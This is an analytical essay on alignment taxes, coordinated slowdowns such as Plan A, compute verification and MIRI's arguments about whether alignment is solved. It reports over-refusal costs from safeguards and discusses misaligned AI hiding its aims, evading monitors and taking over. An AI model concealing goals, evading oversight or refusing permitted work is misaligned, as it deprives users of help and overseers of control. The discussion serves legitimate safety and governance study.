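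More recent measurements vary widely. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took an open model trained to reason step by step and trained it further on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. When the examples were short, direct refusals, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the original model scored before it was trained to reason. When the examples included longer reasoning, accuracy fell by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. The refusal training took about ten minutes on eight chips, so the development tax was negligible compared with the performance tax.

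Better methods can recover much of this loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewriting the safety examples to resemble the model's own output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over ordinary training on the short refusals. An earlier review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), found that other mitigation methods still left a slight loss.

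Companies have also reduced the cost of safeguards in their products. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that block attempts to get dangerous information out of its models. The first version added 23.7% to computing costs. A later version added about 1%, mainly because a check that uses very little computing power screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a more demanding filter. The later version was also harder to defeat, so the company didn't have to trade safety for efficiency in this case.

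A technique can lower a model's average performance only slightly and still make it much less useful to some users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send questions on sensitive topics to a weaker model or refuse them. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. A biologist might move to a competitor because of these safeguards, even though an accountant might never notice them.

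Anthropic accepted this loss of performance to avoid a delay. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model by "weeks or months". In August the company reported that an update had cut the number of biology questions going to a weaker model by about 85%. It could start with a crude safeguard and improve it later because the safeguard worked from the first day. The slow method doesn't allow this, since its users have no evidence of safety until the two years are over.

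Most of these measurements concern refusals and misuse, and a model that refuses to help with weapons might still have goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined a tradeoff closer to the problem of loss of control. It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one while being easier to monitor for misbehaviour. OpenAI calls the extra computation or slightly lower capability a "monitorability tax", and thinks developers may have to accept it as models improve. Nobody knows how large the tax would be for a technique that reliably aligned much more capable systems.

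### Paying the tax or reducing it

According to *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes two responses to an alignment tax. People can find ways to pay it, for instance by persuading developers or helping them coordinate. They can also reduce it by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align. Governments can also make unaligned systems more expensive. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* compares this to environmental and consumer protection laws, which made it good business for companies to meet the public's needs.

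The argument for reducing the tax is that if it is low enough, most developers will adopt the technique voluntarily, and the world may not need a difficult agreement. Some proposals try to lower it by using knowledge an AI system already has. Developers could state a language-model agent's goals in ordinary language and have separate processes review its plans. Or they could find how a system represents a concept such as human flourishing and make the system value whatever matches that representation. These methods would need little extra computation and would suit the kinds of AI companies are already building. But they are untested on highly capable systems, and it is unclear whether the goals would stay the same as a system learned and changed itself. A promising method could also give developers an excuse to go at full speed before anyone knew whether it worked.

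Even a plan that worked might not spread by itself. In some versions of Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms may race if the danger to each is low enough. This can be true even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, so keeping pace with it would barely slow them.

### At what tax is the problem solved?

Under the method standard, the size of the tax mostly doesn't matter. A technique that adds 1% to the cost of a system and one that multiplies it by ten both count as solutions, as long as the system is still useful. Suppose researchers found the more expensive technique and then spent ten years reducing its tax to 10%. If Christiano is right, that technical work would greatly improve the chance of avoiding catastrophe. But under the method standard, the researchers had already solved alignment before the ten years began, and had been working on something else since.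 That seems wrong, because they would be doing much the same work as before, on the same technique.

The outcome standard takes account of the tax, but any cutoff depends on the competition, so a merger between two developers could change the problem from unsolved to solved. On this standard, "solved" is informative only if the speaker also gives the size and kind of the tax, and the lead or level of enforcement that developers would need to bear it. For the costly method, the speaker might say "solved for a developer at least two months ahead of any unsafe rival".

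## Is a technique finished if it needs a slowdown or outside inspection to work?

A developer two months ahead of its rivals could use that lead to apply an alignment technique or to look for one that nobody has found yet. People who call for a slowdown in AI development often want time for both, but the two kinds of delay have different implications for whether alignment is solved.

When nobody has a working technique, delay is an input to research, like money or computing power, and alignment is unsolved on both the method standard and the outcome standard. With the slow method, researchers already know what to do. They still need coordination to use the method, which includes two years of checks.

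A slowdown can be needed to develop a technique or to carry it out. To tell which, suppose somebody gave today's developers complete instructions for the technique. If they could follow the instructions without slowing down, any delay before that was research time. If they would still have to wait, for example because the instructions include a two-year freeze, the delay is part of the technique.

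A short or partial slowdown is easier to arrange than a long, full one, and it might help researchers find a technique even if it was far too short for applying a slow one. If the leading developers slowed down by three months, researchers would have three more months in which they might find something, although less careful rivals might catch up in the meantime. Those three months would be almost useless to a developer using the slow method, which needs the full two years.

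A technique that took a worldwide slowdown to discover might need no coordination afterwards. If it were cheap and quick to use, most developers would probably adopt it, and the slowdown could end.

### A plan to slow down until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a detailed proposal for such a slowdown, called Plan A, in July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan is written as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

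Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explained its four principles in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would gain time by prohibiting intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve faster and faster. They would make developers publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. They would let several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no single project could dominate. Finally, they would keep progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began, because these would either have remote kill switches or be in third countries such as Mongolia and Canada.

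Under the plan, developers would first rely on control, meaning safeguards that stop an AI system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. They would then use better data, redesigned training and tools for examining a model's inner workings to produce AIs about as capable as top human experts. These AIs would be honest in practice, though nobody could guarantee it in every situation. Vast numbers of them would then work on alignment, and might eventually design systems that people could understand thoroughly or even prove safe. Capabilities would stay at expert level in the meantime, and governments could keep extending the pause if alignment remained unsolved.

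Most of this time is for research, so even if everything went well, alignment would remain unsolved by either standard for most of the 2030s. In Carlsmith's terms, the world would be avoiding the problem during those years, because nobody would have built superintelligent agents. Kokotajlo thinks a robust solution probably exists and that his plan could find it, but he accepts that there may not be one.

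The research might also succeed and still produce a technique that depends on coordination. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough supplement to the plan, written for a company with a lead of only 1 to 12 months. If that company solves alignment with a low alignment tax, it can share the solution and its competitors will use it. If the tax remains high, competitors who are racing hard will refuse. The company would then have to outrace them, stop them through regulation or sabotage, or persuade everyone to accept the tax. So if a ten-year slowdown produced a method with a high tax, governments would probably need a further agreement to make developers use it.

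### Is three months enough?

Kokotajlo thinks it is probably "literally not possible to have an aligned superintelligence" at the maximum possible speed. He compares this to building a safe car without spending anything on seat belts or airbags. Taken literally, the claim is weak, because any precaution that uses money, computing power or time slows a developer slightly. It would be true even if alignment delayed the developer by only one day. The length of the delay matters more than whether there is one.

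Some people expect a slowdown of a few months to be enough, which would let American developers keep their lead over China. Kokotajlo thinks three months in total is far too short, because he expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess or to restart training with a different design.

He also thinks safe designs may be less efficient. Current models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. If a new design reasoned in a form that people couldn't read and was five times as efficient, developers who stayed with readable text would fall behind. As a rough estimate of the effect, making research five times as expensive would add about ten months in Li Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, from the previous section. This delay would be part of the technique, because developers would face it even with complete instructions.

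His other main reason is that failures can stay hidden. A capable misaligned AI might conceal its aims until it no longer needed to, so researchers can't simply test a system, see what goes wrong and fix it. But waiting alone doesn't expose a hidden failure, because an AI that can pass every test for three months can presumably pass the same tests for ten years. Time helps only if researchers use it to invent better tests or understand training well enough to depend less on tests. The plan's middle stages are meant for this work.

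Kokotajlo thinks even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people could finish the work in a few years. He says researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect things to go wrong before that point, because the people in charge will approve AIs that only seem aligned. If they are right, the slowdown would produce a huge AI workforce that nobody should trust with alignment research.

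Kokotajlo and his co-authors give a 5–20% chance that governments will carry out Plan A or something like it. These figures are quick guesses, and according to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his. He also gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that governments carry out such a plan and avoid total catastrophe. Kokotajlo still prefers the plan because he thinks the alternatives he has considered are more dangerous.

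### How long could a slowdown last?

Governments may be unable to extend a pause indefinitely, even if their agreement allows it. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, gives three reasons in *Introducing Plan A*. First, agreements collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades. Second, each country might hide about 1.5% of its chips, which could give it a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Third, training keeps getting cheaper, so a dangerous system might eventually need only the hardware of a university department, and inspectors could then no longer find everyone able to build one.

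For these reasons, Alexander wants the deal to achieve its aims within a decade or two. That would be plenty of time for the slow method, which needs only two years. The limits are more worrying for research, since nobody knows how long it will take.

In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make restrictions on giant data centres useless. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research as well, whereas Plan A would require developers to publish it.

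Gan's model shows how much depends on this point. Suppose a secret project starts with AI that can already automate machine learning engineering, and has a constant supply of computing power equal to 1.5% of the world's total at the start. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the time it needs is

T = 31.7 / √(0.015a) months

where a is the improvement in efficiency from a new algorithm. With no improvement (a = 1), the project takes about 22 years. A tenfold improvement cuts this to about 7 years, and a hundredfold improvement cuts it to about 2. This is only an illustration, and it treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more computing power. But it suggests that the plan could survive a secret project or a moderate improvement in algorithms more easily than a secret project with a very large improvement.

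The plan's defenders replied that Plan A also includes measures to slow dangerous algorithmic progress. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* added that there have rarely been sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the frontier uses. In the discussion of the announcement, one of the plan's authors accepted that limits on sharing research would have some benefits, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. Another commenter noted that if the American and Chinese governments both had such an algorithm and kept it from everyone else, each could still run it in secret.

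Kokotajlo's more general reply about secret projects is that anyone who thinks a small one could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the large companies, which have far more computing power, to reach it within months if there is no deal. This is a good argument that the plan would be better than a race, but it doesn't show that the slowdown would last long enough to solve alignment.

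Tom Davidson raised a different problem, also discussed in the interview. Plan A lets countries keep building data centres while it holds back the development of more capable AI. If the deal broke down and nobody destroyed the new data centres, the race that followed could be much faster than one without any deal. A government that destroyed a rival's data centres would probably lose its own, and it might decide that the damage to its economy would be too great. Davidson would restrict new computing power and allow more progress in software.

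Kokotajlo thinks this is a reasonable alternative, but he prefers to let computing power grow because people can destroy a data centre but cannot uninvent an algorithm. Extra computing power would also help developers offset an alignment tax. If a technique made AI ten times less efficient, he thinks they could make up the difference by waiting a year or two for ten times as much computing power. Waiting works only while nobody else uses the extra computing power to build stronger unaligned systems, so the technique would still depend on the agreement.

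Richard Ngo criticizes the scenario's order of events. He thinks domestic concerns may drive AI policy more than competition with China does. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before seeking a deal. One of his tentative ideas is to require them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, which he guesses might slow progress by 25–50%. He thinks this would slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American ideas. If he is right, one country could gain some research time without any agreement. That would not be enough for the slow method, which requires a complete freeze.

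### What can outsiders check?

The slow method and the inspected method both need a way to check on rivals. Inspectors have to determine whether a developer's declared computers are doing what it claims and whether it has any undeclared ones.

The easiest things to check are physical. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it for frontier AI. Few companies can design advanced AI chips, and few factories can make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. They could trace most existing chips through sales records or find them in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. Alexander reports an estimate that this would locate 98.5% of them. Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres that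 countries could declare.

The next step is to find out what the chips are doing. In the crudest check, inspectors would visit a data centre and confirm that the machines were off. This needs no new technology, but nobody could use the machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper hosted by Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes a way to check them while they run. Devices on every cable into or out of a data centre would compute a hash of the data passing through, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors could later ask for the original data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it, so the developer couldn't rewrite its records.

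Inspectors could use records like these to repeat some of the calculations and check whether the results match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes a system that could distinguish training from ordinary use and confirm that a data centre was running only approved models.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a small share of the work. If they choose calculations at random and check a fraction p of them, their chance of catching a developer who has falsified m of them is

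1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If inspectors check a random one in every thousand calculations, they have a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsifies 3,000 of them, but only a 10% chance of catching one who falsifies 100. Random checks therefore work much better against a long secret training run than against a brief violation.

The plan estimates that developing and making the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, far less than the costly method's 30% tax. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme could have the new system working in 6 to 18 months, and Alexander says the technology is one to two years from being ready. The loss of trade secrets may be a bigger drawback than the expense.

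### Was the technique applied, and did it work?

Inspectors who know how much computing power a developer used still know little about whether it applied a particular alignment technique. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even an accurate figure for the total computing power used in training, or for the share used in training, would not be enough to rule out secret AI development. Inspectors would need details of the training itself.

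Kokotajlo would make developers publish those details so that academics, governments and rival companies can look for problems. Some of his coauthors thought more ordinary audits would probably be enough. He worries that auditors who visited once a month would miss what happened between visits, or that a company might disguise dangerous training as harmless alignment research. But he thinks publication is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. Another possibility is to let a rival country's AI examine the training records, report only whether the developer broke a rule, and then be deleted. The technology for this doesn't exist yet.

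Inspectors could confirm that a developer had followed every step of a technique and still not know whether the resulting system was safe. The example of the inspected method assumes that the method works, so evidence that a rival had used it would also be evidence that the rival's system was aligned. But a real technique might work on current models and fail on more capable ones, in which case even perfect inspections would show only that every developer had used the same flawed technique.

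Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve an AI system they wrongly believe is safe, especially in the first years of the deal. He worries less about the deal breaking down. With better verification, regulators could learn what a company had done, but they would still have to judge whether it was enough.

### Can researchers design a technique that is easier to inspect?

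Suppose researchers found two versions of the inspected method that were equally cheap and equally effective. One is a published program that runs throughout training. In the other, a company's experts adjust the training data using their own judgement and trade secrets. Inspectors could check the program by repeating a random sample of its calculations. To check the experts' work, they might need to question the experts and see the trade secrets, and they could still be unsure whether the work was done properly.

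Both versions would produce the same aligned systems, but rivals who distrust each other would find the published program much easier to adopt. Ease of inspection is therefore partly a technical property of an alignment technique, and researchers could try to improve it as they try to reduce the alignment tax. Since inspections cost money and expose trade secrets, it would make sense to count them as part of that tax.

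Inspection may also work less well for alignment techniques that are quick to apply. If a technique took only ten minutes, like the refusal training in the *Safety Tax* experiments, a developer might apply it under inspection and reverse it afterwards with a similarly small amount of hidden computing. Inspectors could check that data centres ran only the approved version of the model, but this wouldn't cover undeclared chips. A technique that shaped the whole of training might be harder to undo, and random checks would be more likely to reveal that a developer had skipped it.

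But how easy a technique is to inspect also depends on things outside it. Inspectors can check a published program only if they have access to the computers that run it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that some activities would be hard to verify for both technical and political reasons, particularly AI in mobile devices used as weapons. It also suggests that research and policy decisions made now could reduce the cost and security risks of later inspections. Some of that work would be on alignment techniques, but much would be on chips, data centres and rules for inspectors.

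Easy inspection would also help the costly method less than the inspected method, because developers caught skipping the costly one would still save the 30% unless governments penalised them.

Some problems would remain even if developers and governments all wanted an agreement. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling may leave the Chinese government unable to say where all its chips are. It might want a deal and still be unable to prove that it had no secret project. A better alignment technique wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't show where the chips are.

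## Why would MIRI researchers call the problem unsolved?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers are among the most pessimistic in AI safety. It began in 2000 with technical research on alignment. It turned towards policy and public communication in mid-2023, according to Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

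MIRI researchers call alignment unsolved mainly because they think nobody has a technique that would be adequate even for a careful developer. If they are right, alignment is unsolved on both the method standard and the outcome standard, and rivals have no technique yet to adopt or refuse. Some researchers at AI companies agree that no such technique exists. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". MIRI researchers also make arguments about deadlines and rivals, some of which would still apply if somebody found a technique.

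### The argument of *AGI Ruin*

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 points about why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, would accept a system that carried out a decisive feat of superhuman engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't require proof that the system is safe, or that it share human values exactly. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. He thinks a developer who met this standard could probably reduce the risk to under 5% with slightly more effort, but that nobody is on course to meet it.

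One reason is that the first attempt at a dangerous level of intelligence has to succeed, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Suppose researchers have many ideas, each with an independent 10% chance of working. If they could survive their failures and try 20 ideas, they would have an 88% chance of finding one that worked, compared with 10% for a single try. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems first, but Yudkowsky expects many of the problems to appear only in more capable ones. For instance, a system has little reason to attempt a takeover until it could succeed.

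Researchers also have to succeed within a time limit. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. As chips and algorithms improve, weaker and weaker groups will follow. He expects that if Google DeepMind found that a system was planning to kill people and refused to run it, Facebook's AI laboratory would still destroy the world two years later. Even if every powerful developer held back, that would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

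Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from 100 years in the future containing all the simple ideas that really work. He compares these ideas to a very simple function that researchers now use in neural networks. For decades they used a more complicated one that worked less well, because nobody had discovered and popularised the simple one. He doesn't claim that human scientists would fail if they had a century and unlimited retries.

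The textbook implies that the difficulty of alignment depends on how much time and how many retries researchers have. An agreement that gave them 50 more years would make the same technical problem easier. *AGI Ruin* places most of the difficulty in finding a technique rather than in getting everyone to use it.

A commenter on the essay objected that many alignment researchers expect AI to improve gradually, with no project gaining a vast lead and smaller disasters giving early warning. Developers would then have many chances to correct mistakes and spread good practices. The containable incidents of 2026 fit this view better than the prediction of a sudden first disaster, and they have given developers failures to learn from. But they are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Yudkowsky argues that the fatal problems won't appear in weaker systems.

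### Would a careful project finish too late?

Some delay would remain even if everyone had the textbook. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argues that aligning an advanced system takes extra code, extra testing and a willingness to do some things more slowly. He compares two projects with the same ideas about how to build capable AI and similar computing power. One is responsible, hurrying where it can but keeping a better than 25% chance of success, and the other cuts every possible corner. He claims the responsible project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

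If the careless project takes T years, the responsible one is therefore late by at least

min(T/2, 2) years

A project that would otherwise take 18 months takes at least nine months longer. In Li Gan's model of the takeoff, making research about four times as expensive would cause the same delay, so the delay is a much larger tax than the costly method's 30%. For any project of four years or more, the minimum delay is two years, which is how long the slow method's checks take.

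Yudkowsky expects developers to need separate systems that monitor the main one and human approval for its major actions. He also expects they will need to be ready to stop and investigate whenever something surprising happens. Much of this work has to be done in sequence. His evidence comes mostly from other kinds of engineering. NASA, for example, produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. Such comparisons make a delay likely, but they don't show how long it would be.

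This argument addresses the hypothetical question more directly than most of *AGI Ruin* does, because it still applies after researchers have found a technique. Suppose the leading developer is two years ahead, but building its system carefully adds two years. Even if it knew exactly how to build an aligned system, it would finish at the same time as its careless rivals.

### One project instead of an agreement

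In 2022 Yudkowsky did not expect a treaty to deal with those rivals. He argued that one of the first projects to build AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single very large task that stops anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His example was burning all GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He said he didn't advocate this and used it only to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be.

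A pivotal act would make universal adoption unnecessary, because one developer using the alignment technique could prevent the others from building dangerous systems. This may be why Yudkowsky can accept such a high risk from a single system. If six developers each ran a system with an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 98%. Even at 5% each, it would be 26%. The real figures would probably be lower, since developers using the same technique would tend to succeed or fail together. Still, a technique good enough for one pivotal act could be too unreliable for general use.

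The plan also makes the technical problem harder, because a weak system can't carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky thinks no task is both easy enough for a harmlessly weak AI and powerful enough to stop every other project. People also couldn't rely on checking the AI's plan in advance, because they would need the AI to find plans they couldn't work out themselves. Nate Soares of MIRI similarly writes in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022) that people can already build AI that won't destroy the world, and that the hard part is building AI that is safe and can also end the period of acute danger.

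The developer of an aligned AI might fail to stop rival projects, or never try. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a project whose aligned AI is too weak to do anything spectacular. The project might have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them and then monitor the world for new ones. This could fail or escalate to nuclear war. The people in charge might also lose their nerve, and AGI could then spread until there was a disaster. In the discussion of Soares's post, Greg Colbourn worried that a rival might launch its own unfinished system if it saw its chips being destroyed.

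In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI at the time, answered a related objection that a few people would be deciding for everyone. He wrote that a fire department should put out an immediate fire before asking for everyone's views. His comparison is fair if the project's AI is aligned, but a project that is wrong about that may cause the disaster it was trying to prevent.

Bensinger listed two other ways to stop AGI from spreading. One was to develop another powerful technology first, such as computer emulations of human brains. The other was to use existing technology to enforce a ban, for example by prohibiting GPUs outside a single international project and monitoring the whole world for violations. A ban seemed impossible to him in 2022.

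### From a pivotal act to a halt

Three years later, MIRI's policy researchers were recommending an international halt. Barnett and Scher describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and list about 400 research questions about them. They want governments first to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. Governments would then use it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. The moratorium would last until the field has good reason to believe that it can continue safely, which could take decades.

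The table gives their risk ratings. "Lock-in" means the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop AI development, then stop it together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
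| Light-Touch | Companies continue much as they do now, with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold back because rivals threaten to sabotage their projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The US National Project resembles a pivotal act in that a single project would try to turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else. Barnett and Scher think the project would be unacceptably dangerous. It would have to stay ahead of other countries without starting a war, avoid building misaligned AI in its hurry, and keep its own leaders from seizing power. They prefer the Halt, but they call it difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy". Their ratings are judgements, and the low risk of loss of control under a Halt presumably depends on the Halt lasting.

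Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). One reader divides its argument into three claims: no alignment plan works even on paper; if one did, people would fail to make it work on the first critical try, however careful they were; and they won't be careful, because they will race. On this reading, each claim alone would be enough for disaster. The hypothetical question assumes that the technique exists and works, which makes the first two claims false and leaves only the third to test.

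MIRI researchers followed the book with a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could still use current, safe AI. The proposal relies heavily on verification because the parties don't trust each other, and the researchers concede that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

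Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might not be enough. One commenter replied that a ban on AI research would also slow alignment research, which benefits from experimenting on capable models and using them as research assistants. Another expected the international body to approve exceptions for safety researchers who needed more computing power. It is difficult to decide how far exceptions could go, because somebody has to build a more capable model before researchers can experiment on it.

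By September 2026, campaigners outside MIRI had taken the idea of a ban to legislators. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. He reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that on 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced similar American legislation. He also claims that merely slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. This claim is hard to accept if extra time could help researchers find a technique, as *AGI Ruin* implies.

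MIRI's treaty would stop developers from building superintelligence, however much they spent on safety. A treaty to spread the costly alignment method would let them build it if they paid the extra 30%. In Carlsmith's terms, a world under MIRI's treaty would be avoiding the alignment problem. MIRI's support for its treaty therefore doesn't show that its researchers would reject an alignment technique that needed a treaty. If they found such a technique during the halt, governments might even use the same inspectors to check that everyone applied it.

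### What would MIRI researchers say about the hypothetical technique?

None of these MIRI authors directly says whether a working technique that needs global coordination would solve alignment. Their definitions support different answers, so what follows is inference.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks for good reason to believe that a "pivotally useful" AGI will not kill everyone. The costly method could pass this test if a developer had a large enough lead to absorb the 30%, finish first and stop its rivals. The inspected method could also pass if one developer were willing to go first. The slow method would probably fail, because rivals could build dangerous systems during the two-year freeze. This test is stricter than the method standard, because the aligned system has to be powerful enough and arrive in time. But it doesn't require all developers to cooperate, so a technique could fail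 to spread and still count as a solution.

Bensinger uses the word in a way that is closer to the method standard. He defines alignment as the ability to direct an AGI reliably at a chosen task without catastrophic side effects. He treats choosing the right task and making the AGI capable enough as separate requirements, and he thinks people might not need to solve alignment if they could enforce a ban. On this definition, all three hypothetical methods would solve alignment for any developer able to use them. But Bensinger finds it "weird" to divide the whole problem into alignment and governance, partly because building an exceptionally competent AI company doesn't fit well under either.

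Scher and colleagues also argue that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would still need time to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and concentration of power. But these are dangers from AI under someone's control, and the hypothetical question is about rivals whose AI obeys nobody.

The reader who divided the book's argument into three claims also guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares would say that even if somebody else's alignment plan worked, everyone would still die because companies would race. This guess fits what the two have written, but it leaves open whether they would call alignment unsolved or say that humanity had solved it and died anyway. MIRI researchers would almost certainly think that the world was still in danger, but they are less likely to agree on whether to call alignment solved.

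### Can any research result meet the outcome standard?

Defenders of the method standard can object that the outcome standard makes alignment impossible to solve by research, because politics can always fail. Even if every developer had Yudkowsky's textbook, one of them might ignore it, so a research team's success would depend on the decisions of company executives and presidents.

The outcome standard can reasonably require a technique to withstand only the competition people can expect. This objection would be decisive if the technique had to withstand every possible rival. Engineers likewise design a bridge for the traffic and weather they expect. Nobody blames the design if an army blows the bridge up, but the design is bad if the bridge collapses under ordinary lorries, even if it would have stood had every lorry driver agreed to stay away. Developers' temptation to save 30% is as predictable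 as the lorries, while a developer who wants a catastrophe is more like the army.

Some research results could meet this version of the standard. A free, quick technique might meet it if the few developers who refused to use it were too weak to do much harm. Researchers could also make a failing technique succeed by reducing its alignment tax from 30% to 1%, without any change in politics.

Deciding what competition to expect is harder, because it will change over time. Bensinger expects that people will eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a personal computer, unless somebody prevents it. In the earlier toy calculation, the risk was 10% if one of six developers skipped the technique. On the same assumptions, the risk is 41% if 100 groups can build such systems and five skip the technique, even though a larger share of them use it. Another commenter on Soares's post, aogara,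 expected governments and large companies to stay well ahead of individuals and contain any rogue systems they built, in which case the later risk could be much lower.

Anyone who claims that a technique meets the outcome standard should therefore state the period the claim covers and the conditions they forecast, such as "solved for the developers and laws we expect over the next ten years". An unexpected treaty might later change that judgement, but it would still have been reasonable when it was made.

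People who call a technique inadequate also have to predict what developers will do. If they expect a few reckless developers to ignore any technique, however easy it is to adopt, and to remain powerful enough to destroy the world, their standard is almost as impossible to meet as its critics claim. Only a technique that lets somebody stop those developers could then meet it. This reasoning led Yudkowsky to the idea of a pivotal act.

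## Why do AI companies treat adoption as a separate governance problem?

An AI company can test an alignment technique on its own systems but cannot make its rivals use it. In their research documents, the leading companies therefore focus on finding techniques and leave adoption mostly to governments and industry agreements. This division became harder to maintain in 2026, when leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits that no company could impose alone.

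### What do the research documents cover?

Google DeepMind makes this distinction most explicitly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways AI could severely harm humanity into four areas. In misuse, a user tells a system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm its developer didn't intend. Mistakes are harms a system causes without realising it. Structural risks arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or aligning one system would not have prevented the harm.

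The paper covers only technical work on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because each often needs its own remedy and a developer can do much less about problems that require new norms or institutions. They call technical solutions "only half of the picture", with governance as the other half. They especially want wider agreement on safety standards, so that competition doesn't cause a race to the bottom.

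If a company skipped the costly method and lost control of its system, the failure would look like misalignment, because aligning that one system would have prevented it. But if several other companies felt the same pressure to skip the method, one of them might have caused a disaster instead, which makes the risk structural too. Shah and colleagues expect many real cases to combine areas of risk, and suggest using the remedies for each. Here, the costly method would be one remedy, and somebody would still have to find another for the pressure to skip it.

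Shah and colleagues also favour safeguards that developers can quickly add to current training methods, because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Their plan doesn't assume that anyone will limit the pace of AI progress. The slow method, with its two-year freeze, would be of little use to them. They cite lack of time and don't mention competition, but a safeguard that one company can add quickly should be quick for its rivals to add too.

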